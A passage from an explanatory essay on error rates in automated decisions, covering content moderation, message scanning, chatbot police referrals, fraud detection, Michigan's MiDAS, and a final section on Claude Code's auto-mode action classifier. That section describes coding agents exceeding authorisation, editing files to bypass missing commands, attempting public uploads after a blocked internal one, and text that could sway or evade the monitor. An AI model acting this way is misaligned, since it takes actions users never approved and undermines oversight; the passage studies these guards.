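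Meta's reported reduction in mistakes does not necessarily mean its decisions became more accurate. If a company removes half as much and its precision stays the same, it makes half as many mistakes. Meta's spam removals fell from 730 million in the last quarter of 2024 to 366 million in the next, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*, which also noted that Meta had not explained how it calculated the reduction. Better classifiers probably helped, but the published figures don't show how much.

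More harmful content also got through, though the increase was small at first. Meta estimates prevalence, the share of content views that go to content that breaks its rules. On Facebook, the prevalence of bullying rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, and that of violent content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributed the rise in bullying to a spike in sharing, and the rise in violent content partly to more sharing and partly to its efforts to make fewer mistakes.

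By the second quarter of 2026, the prevalence of violent content on Facebook had reached 0.20–0.21%, about three times its level before the change, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Meta had changed how its reviewers label the samples in 2025, and it attributed the 2026 rise to real-world events, so higher thresholds do not account for all of the increase. Over the same six months, the prevalence of nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta credited to its language models.

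Meta first published worldwide figures for precision, the share of removals that were correct, in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). Precision was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, and by mid-2026 the figures were about 91% and 92%. Meta also said it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted. According to Nightingale in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, that still came to more than 36.5 million items on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in three months, which is more than half a million a day across the two platforms.

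To get these figures, Meta's reviewers sample removed content and decide whether each item broke the rules. Meta's *Precision* (2025) notes that these reviewers sometimes make mistakes too. Because they apply Meta's own policies, a removal under a bad rule counts as correct.

The average can also hide large differences between rules. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) reports that Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of items a quarter for spam but fewer than 10 million for violence and incitement. Suppose it removes 300 million posts for spam at 92% precision and 8 million for violence at 60%. Its overall precision would be 91%, even though four in ten of the posts removed for violence had not broken that rule.

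Platformer's *Facebook admits its mistakes* (2022) quotes the content moderation scholar Evelyn Douek, who argues that since moderation always involves error, people should ask how much error is reasonable and which kinds to prefer. Meta's published averages help with the first question. Answering the second would require the false positive and false negative rates for each rule, because wrongly deleting a spam-like advert does much less harm than wrongly accusing someone of abusing children.

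### Scanned messages in Europe

A temporary exemption from EU privacy law let companies voluntarily scan private messages for child abuse, but it lapsed on April 3, 2026 without a replacement. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Snapchat said they would keep scanning, according to The Star's *EU warns urgent to patch legal gap on online child sex abuse* (2026).

Under the exemption, companies had to report their error rates to the European Commission. They counted different things, as the table shows. The last two rows are from Meta's own worldwide reports, for comparison.

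| Company and period | What counts as an error | Out of | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, EU, 2024 | 10 items that reviewers did not confirm | 1,834 items flagged by hash matching | 0.54% |
| Yubo, EU, 2024 | Cases in which moderators took no action | Cases flagged as grooming | 13% |
| Meta, EU, 2024 | About 1,800 decisions reversed on appeal | 1.5 million items acted on | 0.12% |
| Facebook, all rules, third quarter of 2025 | Wrong removals, estimated from samples | All removals | Under 10% |
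| Facebook and Instagram, all rules, third quarter of 2025 | Wrong removals, estimated from samples | Everything people posted | Under 0.1% |

Meta's 0.12% error rate is the least informative of the EU figures, because it counts a mistake only if the user appealed and won. Users appealed about 76,900 of the 1.5 million decisions, or 5%, so the other 95% are counted as correct. If those decisions were wrong as often as the appealed ones, the total would be about 35,000 mistakes instead of 1,800. That estimate is probably too high, since innocent people are more likely to appeal. But reviewers can also wrongly reject an appeal, as Ryan's case suggests. LinkedIn reported an error rate of 0%, but it found only one abusive image all year and reversed no bans.

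US platforms send reports of suspected child sexual abuse to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes them to other countries. Germany's federal police, the BKA, received 205,728 of these reports in 2024. Of those, 106,353 (52%) were criminally relevant under German law. These figures are from BMI, BKA and UBSKM (2025), a joint release by the interior ministry, the police and the government's commissioner on child sexual abuse. In 2023, the share was about 50%, based on the count of relevant reports in Bundestag (2025), a parliamentary paper.

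The German figure measures how much irrelevant material the police receive, whatever the reason, so it does not show that scanners are wrong half the time. A scanner can correctly find something that breaks a platform's rules or American law but is legal in Germany. Swedish authorities told the Commission that some of the reports they receive do not describe crimes under Swedish law.

Later stages are even harder to interpret. Heise online's *Sexual abuse* states that the BKA forwarded cases from the 2024 reports to state authorities 16,000 times. That equals about 8% of the number of reports, but one case can combine several reports about the same person, so the other 92% were not necessarily useless.

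More reports do not always lead to more investigations, judging by Denmark's figures. Between 2022 and 2024, reports there rose by 44%, from 7,556 to 10,918, while new cases fell by 15%, from 2,474 to 2,097. The additional reports may have been weaker, or the police may have had no time for them. In 2023, Swedish police ran a national operation to clear reports they had set aside, some from as far back as 2018. When there is a backlog, time spent reading irrelevant reports may delay help for a child in danger.

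The Commission found the data insufficient to decide whether scanning is proportionate, but saw no sign that it isn't. Breyer, in *Chat control evaluation report*, objects that missing evidence cannot justify searching private messages. He is right that the Commission's conclusion is weak. Its report mentions thousands of identified children, but Germany's figure of 19,344 for 2024 includes cases unrelated to the internet. However, the data are also too incomplete to show that scanning achieves little. Some countries did trace results to NCMEC reports, and Estonia and Sweden confirmed that their conviction counts included only cases that began with those reports.

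### Reporting chatbot users to the police

AI companies also scan conversations and sometimes report users to the police. In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, before taking her own life, according to police. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

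In the Tumbler Ridge case, automated detection worked. OpenAI's system flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account after she described scenes of gun violence over several days, and about a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police, according to The Decoder. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a law firm's critical account based on Wall Street Journal reporting, says some employees wanted to alert the police. Management decided against it. OpenAI contacted the police only after the attack, as Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) reported.

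OpenAI had a much higher threshold for a referral than for a ban, which makes sense because a wrong referral can do much more harm. At the time, a referral required a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". OpenAI's vice-president O'Leary (2026) wrote in a letter to the Canadian government that reviewers had not identified planning that met this standard.

She also described looser criteria, under which a conversation may now qualify even if the user does not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account if it found it today. The company had made changes over "the past several months", so it apparently began loosening the rules before the attack.

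The ban itself did little. The attacker had used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public.

One argument against a lower threshold for reporting users is that very few of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users will ever attack anyone. Many more write crime fiction, vent their anger or describe violent thoughts they want help with. Suppose that 50 of 500 million users are planning an attack. Under strict criteria, the company reports 30 of them and 1 in a million of the other users, or about 500 people. Under looser criteria, it reports 40 of them and 1 in 100,000 of the others, or about 5,000 people.

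| | Attackers reported | Harmless people reported | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict criteria | 30 | 500 | 6% |
| Looser criteria | 40 | 5,000 | 0.8% |

The looser criteria catch ten more attackers but also flag 4,500 more harmless people, or 450 for each additional attacker. Some of those people could be in a mental health crisis when the police arrive. Others might stop telling a chatbot, or anyone else, about violent thoughts. As in Germany and Sweden, the volume of weak reports could delay the urgent ones.

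Supporters of a lower threshold can accept all these numbers. If each report led to a discreet phone call, 450 calls might be justified by a good chance of preventing a mass shooting. The police may also know things that the company does not, such as whether the person owns guns or has threatened someone before, so a report that is weak on its own could supply the missing evidence. Whether a lower threshold is justified therefore depends largely on what the police do with a report and how often they could prevent the attack.

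Hindsight can make a lower reporting threshold look better than it is. The account that OpenAI failed to report is now widely known, but the public doesn't know how many other accounts looked just as alarming in June 2025 and belonged to people who never hurt anyone. If there were five, OpenAI's old threshold was almost certainly too high, but if there were 50,000, the choice was much harder. O'Leary's letter doesn't include that number, though she promises more transparency about referrals.

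The Next Web (2026) noted in April that the changes were voluntary, that OpenAI could reverse them at any time, and that Canada had no law requiring AI companies to report threats. OpenAI could therefore still set the threshold itself, although other people would bear most of the harm from either kind of mistake.

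## False matches in fraud blocking

Fraud software mainly compares a payment with what the cardholder usually does. The model that Wedge and colleagues built from BBVA's records used 236 features, 93 of them from the payment itself and the rest from the card's history. Other researchers' models also use the number of payments made that day and the time since the last one, because a thief may spend quickly before the owner notices.

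Adding the history raised precision at the same recall from 19%, for a model with only the 93 payment features, to 41% for the full model. Both models were random forests, each combining the answers of 100 simple decision trees into a single score.

Besides approving or declining a payment, the bank can ask for further proof, such as a code sent to the customer's phone. Suppose the payment is for €200 and declining an honest customer costs €20 in lost profit and goodwill. Suppose also that 5% of honest customers give up when asked for a code, and that 10% of thieves get past it.

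| Chance that the payment is fraudulent | Cheapest action without codes | Cheapest action with codes |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.55% | Approve | Approve |
| 0.55% to 9% | Approve | Ask for a code |
| 9% to 49% | Decline | Ask for a code |
| Above 49% | Decline | Decline |

When the bank can send customers a code, it interrupts more honest customers but refuses far fewer of them. This only helps customers who can receive the code, and a traveller with a foreign SIM card may not be able to.

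### Why moving house looks like theft

A thief with a stolen card often buys from shops the owner has never used, in a different place, for larger amounts and in quick succession. Someone who has just moved house does all of this too. In one week they might buy a fridge, curtains and paint in a town where they have never shopped. Travel or a first large purchase usually changes fewer of these habits at once.

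Britain's Financial Conduct Authority warns banks against treating every unusual transfer as suspicious. Its *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) calls for further enquiry first.

Moving house also makes several warning signs appear together, so a model can easily overcount them. Suppose that 40% of thefts involve an unfamiliar town and 40% involve an unusually large amount, but that each sign appears in only 4% of honest payments. If the signs were independent within each group, both would appear in 16% of thefts and 0.16% of honest payments, a likelihood ratio of 100. But if moves and holidays cause both signs at once, they might appear together in 2% of honest payments and still in 16% of thefts, which gives a ratio of only 8. If 1 in 1,000 payments is fraudulent, a payment with both signs then has about a 0.8% chance of being fraud, but a model that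 assumed independence would estimate 9%. A random forest can learn that the signs go together, but only if its training data include enough people who have moved.

The card's history can also be out of date. Wedge and colleagues tested features that the bank recalculated only every 35 days, which takes much less computation than updating them for every payment. Precision fell from 41% to 36%. The average loss is small, but it is probably greatest for people whose lives have just changed. Five weeks after someone moves, the software might still be comparing their payments with those from their old neighbourhood.

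### What each mistake costs

A missed fraud usually costs about as much as the payment, so losses vary widely, and a model can catch most frauds but save very little money. If thieves make payments of €10, €10 and €980, software that catches only the two small ones has a recall of 67% but prevents just 2% of the loss. *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (2020) describes a measure that avoids this problem. It takes the amount of fraud prevented, subtracts the cost of investigating alerts, and divides the result by the total amount of fraud.

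Correa Bahnsen, Aouada and Ottersten (2015), in *Ensemble of Example-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Decision Trees*, used this measure on 236,735 card payments from a European processing company, 1.5% of them fraudulent. They assumed that every alert costs the same to investigate, whether or not it is right, and that a missed fraud costs the full amount. Under those assumptions, an alert is worth raising when

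probability of fraud × amount > cost of an investigation

An ordinary random forest saved 33% of the money that would have been lost without detection. Applying the cost rule to the same forest's scores raised this to 64%. The best of the paper's new methods, which also took costs into account during training, saved 73%. Most of the gain therefore came from changing the decision rule, which is much easier than building a new model.

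These savings don't account for harm to customers, because the only cost included for a false alarm is the investigator's time. If an investigation costs €3, the rule flags a €30 payment when the chance of fraud is above 10%, but a €3,000 payment when it is above 0.1%. At a 0.1% chance of fraud, 999 of every 1,000 such payments are honest. Flagging them is reasonable if an investigator makes a quick phone call while the payment goes ahead. If the bank declines the payment instead, the rule will often refuse people making their first large purchase.

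Wedge and colleagues did include a cost for refusing honest customers. They assumed that half of those customers would not retry with the same card, and that the bank would then lose its fee of 1.75% of the sale. They tested their model with two thresholds, one chosen for precision and one that also accounted for the amount at stake. The table compares the results with BBVA's existing system on 1.852 million payments.

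| System | Honest payments flagged | Cost of those flags | Frauds missed | Cost of missed frauds | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBVA's existing system | 289,124 | €319,000 | 4,741 | €125,000 | €445,000 |
| New model, chosen for precision | 53,592 | €39,000 | 5,247 | €639,000 | €678,000 |
| New model, weighted by amount | 133,254 | €184,000 | 4,729 | €72,000 | €255,000 |

The most precise version of the model was also the most expensive. It missed only about 500 more frauds than BBVA's existing system, but the frauds it missed averaged €122, compared with €26 for the existing system. Weighting by amount reduced that average to €15. Precision fell to about 22%, but the model still flagged 54% fewer honest payments than the existing system and saved the bank about €190,000.

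That ranking depends on the assumption that a false alarm costs the bank only half of a 1.75% fee, which is less than a cent per euro. On these assumptions, the bank should refuse any payment with more than about a 0.9% chance of fraud. If each false alarm also cost the bank more than about €5.30 in phone calls and lost goodwill, the precise version would be cheaper than the one weighted by amount. A single call to customer service could plausibly cost that much.

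Merchants lose money too. Wedge and colleagues cite an industry report that put wrongly blocked sales at $118 billion, compared with $9 billion in card fraud. In the same report, 32% of shoppers whose cards were declined stopped buying from that merchant. The $118 billion is the value of the sales, and a merchant loses only the profit on them. At a profit margin of 10%, the loss would be about $12 billion, or less if some customers paid another way, so false declines could cost about as much as the fraud.

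### Payments that never get a label

To train its next model, a bank needs to know which past payments were fraudulent. Investigators label the alerts they check, according to the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system*. If a payment raised no alert, the bank has to wait for the customer to complain. Some customers rarely check their statements, as *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) points out, so some frauds stay in the records as genuine payments. Declined payments often get no reliable label.

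Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues argue in *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2017) that most learning algorithms proposed for fraud detection rely on assumptions that hardly hold in practice. One difficulty is that investigators can promptly check only a small set of payments. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) notes that these are usually the payments with the highest scores. The quickest labels therefore come from payments that the current system already rates as suspicious.

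Automatic declines make this worse. Suppose that 1,000 customers make their first purchase in a new country, 20 of the purchases are fraudulent, and an old rule declines them all. If the bank records every decline as fraud, its next model will learn to treat all such purchases as fraudulent. If the bank leaves out declined payments, the model will have no examples of these purchases, and its predictions will have to rely on other kinds of payment. Either way, the model can't learn that 98% of these customers were honest. The bank can't find the mistake in its figures, because they come from the same records.

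One remedy is to approve a small random share of the payments that the system would decline, and wait to see which ones customers dispute. If the bank approves 5% of the 1,000 purchases, it gets 50 new labels and should expect about one theft. Each of these payments then counts 20 times in training, to represent the ones that the bank still declined. With one theft among 50 payments, the true rate could easily be anywhere from almost zero to 10%. With 20 thefts among 1,000 approved payments, the range narrows to roughly 1% to 3%, but at €100 a payment, the bank loses about €2,000 to fraud.

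A bank that deliberately lets some probably fraudulent payments through can limit the risk by capping the amount and excluding the most suspicious ones, but it will learn nothing about the payments it excludes. It should cover the resulting fraud losses itself, because the customers did not volunteer for the experiment.

Phoning customers after a decline also produces labels, though those who answer may not be typical. To handle labels that arrive late, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues had earlier trained one model on investigators' findings and another on customers' delayed reports, then combined the two. This substantially improved the precision of alerts on real payments, but it does not recover labels for payments that the bank declined and never investigated.

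Even a fraud report does not always produce a correct label. The reports Wedge and colleagues received did not identify individual payments, so the researchers had to match them to payments by card number, date and amount. They found the payment for 111,897 of 122,913 reports of card-number fraud. The payments behind the other 9% of reports may have remained in the bank's records as genuine.

### Delayed transfers and frozen money

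In authorised push payment fraud, a criminal tricks the account holder into making a bank transfer. The victim uses their own phone and password, often from home, so features that would expose a stolen card look normal. Asking "Was this you?" doesn't reveal the fraud either, because the victim will truthfully say yes.

Since October 30, 2024, banks and other payment firms in the UK have been able to delay such a transfer until the end of the fourth business day after they receive the order. To do so, the firm must have reasonable grounds, by the end of the first business day, to suspect that someone other than the payer has committed fraud. Under the FCA's guidance, this requires more than speculation but less than knowledge. The firm may use the delay only to contact the payer or others who can help it decide whether to send the money, such as the police or the recipient's bank, and must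 send it as soon as it establishes that it should.

The firm must also tell the payer about the delay and the reason for it by the end of the next business day, unless the law forbids this or the firm comes to suspect the payer too. The firm must cover any late-payment charge the delay causes, but not wider losses such as a missed investment, so the customer still bears part of the cost of a false match. The rule does not apply to ordinary card payments.

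The FCA's draft guidance listed risk factors for firms to consider. Many firms objected that the list would encourage them to delay a payment whenever any factor was present. Others wanted to keep it because they feared delays to legitimate payments. The FCA removed the list and told firms to consider each payment's circumstances instead. This avoids making any single factor an automatic trigger for delay, but makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a firm is delaying too much. Firms are supposed to record why and for how long they delayed each payment, and whether they eventually sent it. When the guidance appeared, the FCA planned to collect these data through its ordinary supervision and consult later on a permanent system.

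Money-laundering checks are harder on an innocent customer because the bank may not be allowed to explain them. British law restricts "tipping off", which means alerting someone to a suspicion about them, so a customer who could clear up the suspicion with an invoice might never learn what it is. A bank that thinks money may come from crime can ask the National Crime Agency for a defence against prosecution before moving it. The bank may also hold back an incoming payment if releasing it would break money-laundering or terrorism law. The FCA expects firms to track how much incoming money they delay and later release, which gives a rough idea of how many delays were unnecessary.

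Banks also compare customers' names with lists of people under sanctions. The software usually has to accept near matches, because the same Arabic or Russian name can have several spellings in English. Suppose 1,000 of a bank's 2 million customers closely match a name on the list, but only two of them are really on it. Precision is then 0.2%. If comparing birth years as well rules out 95% of the false matches, about 50 innocent customers are still flagged and precision rises to about 4%.

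A traveller's next payment at home will probably look normal, but a person who shares a name with someone on the list will match every time the software checks. Unless the bank records that it has cleared the customer, the shared name can keep causing delays for years.

### Michigan's MiDAS system

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a program called MiDAS to find and penalise people who had claimed benefits fraudulently. In *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". The program followed fixed if-then rules that the agency wrote and a contractor coded.

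MiDAS looked for differences between the wages employers reported and what claimants had told the agency. Many differences had innocent causes. Northern Express, a regional newspaper, describes a claimant named Martin who worked part-time and was paid every two weeks. She reported half of each payment as her weekly income, but her employer reported what she earned in each week, so the figures did not match.

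The agency also created mismatches by averaging wages over a whole quarter. Suppose someone earns $1,300 a week for five weeks, loses the job, and truthfully reports no income for the remaining eight. Averaging turns the $6,500 total into $500 a week for all 13 weeks, so the claimant appears to have hidden $500 in each of the eight weeks without work.

When MiDAS found a mismatch, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants who used the website had ten days to reply, and those who used paper had 14. If they didn't reply in time, the rules required a finding of intentional fraud. Some multiple-choice answers led to the same finding even if the claimant denied any intent. The reasons for claiming that the questionnaire listed included "I needed the money", according to the complaint summarised by the appeals judge Clay (2019) in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc*. The complaint also alleged that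 MiDAS searched up to six years of old claims and often posted the questionnaires to online accounts that people no longer used.

Failing to reply is very weak evidence of intent, because honest people who have moved or stopped claiming benefits often do not reply either. Kristen Mendyk said she never received her questionnaires because she had moved. The agency demanded $32,748 and took $5,984 from her wages and tax refunds. However, she accepted that she had reported the wrong wages, which she said was a mistake, and she later signed a settlement admitting fraud. Another claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, owed $7,095 in supposed overpayments and a penalty of four times that amount. She admitted deleting some of the agency's emails unread because she no longer received benefits.

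The best-known figure about MiDAS, that it was wrong 93% of the time, comes from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's first review, which covered 22,427 cases (FOX 17, 2016). The Wisconsin Law Review applies that figure to more than 60,000 cases, but the agency's final review found a lower rate across all 62,784 cases in which the claimant had not appealed (*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017).

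| How the agency originally decided the case | Cases | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

In total, the agency reversed about 70% of the findings. Most reversals involved people who had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. MiDAS therefore often flagged claims that did have a problem, but it could not distinguish a mistake from a lie. A reversal also does not prove that the claimant had reported everything correctly. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72% of the reversals so far among cases that involved staff to averaged wages. The agency reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer could provide weekly records, and many employers did not.

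Human involvement seems to have helped, although the cases that went to investigators may have differed from the rest. It did not help enough, probably because staff applied the same rules as the computer, including the rule that treated a failure to respond as fraud. One consultant had recommended that an examiner review every decision the system proposed. But the same proposal would have required examiners to get a manager's approval to disagree with the system, which would have made it easier to agree.

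The agency also had less reason than a bank to worry about false positives. A bank loses a fee when it refuses an honest customer, but Michigan collected money when it wrongly accused someone. The state fund that received penalties and interest grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Legislators had just taken $10 million from it to help balance the budget. The accused bore almost all of the losses that might have prompted an early correction, though this does not show that anyone wanted false accusations.

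The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases in August 2015. Its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) describes the court settlement that followed. The agency agreed to obtain wage records that it could assign to particular weeks, send its findings by post as well as email, and wait for the result of an appeal before collecting money. Michigan also passed a law against fraud findings based solely on computer-identified mismatches.

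By August 2017, the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million, but the refunds did not fully compensate people who had lost homes or gone bankrupt in the meantime. In a separate case, the State of Michigan (2022) agreed to pay another $20 million, and a court approved the payment to about 3,000 people in January 2024. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that some people MiDAS had wrongly accused were still failing credit checks in 2024.

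## Guards that check an AI agent's actions

The staff who reviewed MiDAS's findings mostly applied the same rules as the computer. People who review an AI coding agent's actions have a different weakness: they approve nearly everything. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software, originally asked the user before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of these requests, and in August it reported 97%. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so even careful users would approve most of them. But users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, which suggests that they read plans much more closely than commands.

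Approval fatigue is the habit of approving requests without reading them because so many have been routine. It also leads people to turn the requests off. By June 2026, 43% of active command-line users had rules that let the agent run any program in a language such as Python without asking, although such a program can delete files as easily as any other command. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI found similar rules among its own staff.

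Anthropic responded with auto mode, a guard that approves or blocks actions in the user's place. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now lists auto mode as the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions.

### How auto mode checks an action

An allowlist first lets through tools that can't change anything, such as file readers and text search, along with narrow actions the user has approved in advance. Auto mode ignores blanket permissions such as "run any Python program". The agent can also freely create and edit files inside the project folder, because programmers usually keep a history of those files and can undo a bad edit.

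A classifier checks all other actions, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests and changes outside the project. The classifier is itself a language model, originally Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its instructions list more than twenty kinds of action to block, such as mass deletion, sending internal data outside and turning off logging. They also list a few exceptions.

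The classifier must also judge whether the user authorised the action, and its instructions are deliberately strict. It treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised, so "clean up my branches" does not permit the agent to delete a batch of branches (separate lines of work on the same code). By default, the classifier trusts only the code repository in which the agent is working, so a company's own storage counts as an outside destination until someone adds it to the settings. Both rules are bound to block some actions that the user would have wanted.

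The classifier works in two stages. The first has instructions to err towards blocking and gives a one-word answer. If it flags an action, the second stage reads the same material, reasons about it step by step and makes the final decision. The second stage never checks actions the first has passed, so it can only remove blocks.

### What the classifier cannot see

The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Auto mode removes the agent's other text and the results of its earlier calls. An agent about to delete something might write that the user had implicitly agreed, which could lead the classifier to allow the deletion. Tool results are risky because a web page or file can contain an attacker's instructions. When both kinds of text were included, the classifier did worse on Anthropic's test of overreaching actions, which go beyond what the user authorised.

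Hiding the results also causes errors. Suppose a user asks the agent to cancel a stuck job, and the agent looks up the user's jobs and finds that the stuck one is "abc123". The classifier receives the command to cancel abc123 but not the list the ID came from, so it can't determine whether the agent found the right job, picked someone else's or made the ID up. Anthropic accepted this drawback in exchange for protection against planted instructions. It also tried removing the user's messages, which produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

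By August, Anthropic had restored some of the missing facts. The classifier now receives a summary of any unsaved work before the agent runs a command that could discard it. Before the agent uploads code, the classifier also receives information on whether the destination is public or private. Automatic checks supply these facts, so the agent can't use them to influence the classifier's decision.

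### Two stages and their error rates

In March 2026, Anthropic published results from three sets of actions: 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real overreaching actions, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside.

| | Harmless calls blocked | Overreaching actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% | 11 |
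| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% | 208 |

The first stage's likelihood ratio is 93.4/8.5, or about 11. The second stage releases about 95% of the harmless calls that the first stage flags and about 11% of the overreaching ones, so its likelihood ratio is about 19. Multiplying the two ratios gives roughly 208.

The miss rate is much less certain than the false positive rate. If the guard missed 9 of 52 actions, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. In one case, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier counted this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

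Anthropic has since made the guard stricter in some respects. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked it with synthetic examples, and the guard's miss rate on those examples fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic's changes. Anthropic did not report a new false positive rate with that result, so the 0.4% rate applies to an older version.

### What happens after a block

When auto mode blocks an action, the session continues. The agent receives the refusal and the reason as the result of its tool call, with an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block. Anthropic calls this deny-and-continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, auto mode asks the user to decide, or ends the session if no user is available.

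A false positive therefore usually leads to one extra attempt. OpenAI's Codex, a rival coding agent with a similar guard, gives some idea of how often an agent recovers on its own after a denial. Trębacz and colleagues report that the guard denied seven of a typical 10,000 actions inside the company. The agent found another way in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

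Anthropic's second stage lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage would have blocked, but it also spares the user many interruptions. If 1 checked action in 1,000 is out of bounds, the second stage prevents about 780 false blocks for every extra dangerous action it lets through. If each false block wasted only a few seconds, accepting 780 of them could be worthwhile to save a company's database. But with the first stage alone, an agent doing harmless work would reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 235 checked calls on average, compared with 5,000 for both stages. The user would have to step in repeatedly, and approval fatigue would return.

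Deny-and-continue helps less when the blocked action is the only way to do the job. In an unattended session, three false blocks in a row end the work, and this can easily happen if the agent tries small variations of one command. The agent's alternative may also be more dangerous than its original action. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public website, which the guard blocked.

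Users can sometimes overrule a block. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a Codex user can approve one retry of the exact action the guard denied, but the guard reviews the retry and may deny it again. Claude Code has a category of "hard denies", such as sending secrets outside, which the classifier is supposed to refuse even when the user asks for them. A user with a good reason for such an action must leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

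### The guard compared with people

In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used Claude Code in a practice environment. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that the testers approved. The testers refused six that auto mode allowed. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

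The fall from 17% to 5% is good evidence of approval fatigue. The overall figure may exaggerate how careless people are at work, because these testers had no projects of their own to lose, but people would have to be much more careful to close a gap of 75 percentage points.

The experiment measured only misses, so a guard that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic did not report how many harmless commands the testers or the guard refused. Users' 3% rejection rate in ordinary use is no substitute for that figure, because people reject harmless actions for many reasons, such as changing their minds.

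Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged between May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode was still optional then, so the difference may reflect the habits or work of the people who chose it.

Counting blocks doesn't measure false positives. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) reports that 10% of Gusto's sessions had a block and treats this as evidence that the guard does useful work without slowing legitimate tasks, but the count would be the same if every block were wrong. One Gusto engineer said that the blocks he had met made sense. That is encouraging, but it covers only his own work. To find the error rate, someone would have to read a sample of the blocked actions and decide which ones the user had authorised.

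### A test with ambiguous requests

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) did this kind of checking in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, using tasks they designed to be difficult. They gave Claude Code 128 requests to delete old branches, cancel jobs, restart services or remove stored files. A typical request was to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" when the system also contained jobs with nearly identical names that the agent had to leave alone. The researchers listed in advance the items each request covered, and a language model judged each of the agent's 253 changes against that list. A human checker agreed with 44 of 50 of the model's judgments.

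| | Authorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|
| **Auto mode blocked** | 22 | 27 |
| **Auto mode allowed** | 89 | 115 |

Auto mode had a false positive rate of 19.8% and a miss rate of 81%, so it blocked authorised and unauthorised actions at about the same rate, roughly one in five. The likelihood ratio was therefore roughly 1, which means that on these tasks a block was no evidence that the agent had done anything wrong.

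Some of the misses occurred because the guard automatically allowed edits inside the project. The test stored its lists of jobs and files there, and when the agent couldn't find the normal command for cancelling a job, it often edited the job list directly. These edits made up 93 of the 253 actions, and 51 of them were unauthorised. Excluding them lowers the miss rate to 70.3% but raises the false positive rate to 31.9%, because it also removes 42 harmless edits that the guard could never have blocked.

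The rest of the gap comes mainly from the choice of tasks. Most of the 10,000 calls in Anthropic's sample were probably ordinary programming, well within what the user had allowed. Ji and colleagues put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so the right answer depended on who owned a job or which ticket it belonged to. That information is often in the tool results that the classifier doesn't receive. The classifier seems to have relied partly on how risky an action looked, since it blocked 9.2% of authorised actions on low-risk systems but 34.8% on systems in live use.

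The two studies may also define an error differently. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent guesses which job to cancel, the guard should block the action under Anthropic's rules, even if the guess is right. Ji and colleagues would count that block as a false positive. Retries also add to the total, because the agent often retried an authorised restart after the guard blocked it, and the guard blocked it again.

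Both sets of figures can be accurate, since administrators of shared systems probably face far more false blocks than ordinary programmers do. Even on the difficult tasks, auto mode did slightly more good than harm, as the agent safely finished 42 of the 128 tasks with it and 38 without any guard.

### Guards that see more, and guards that see less

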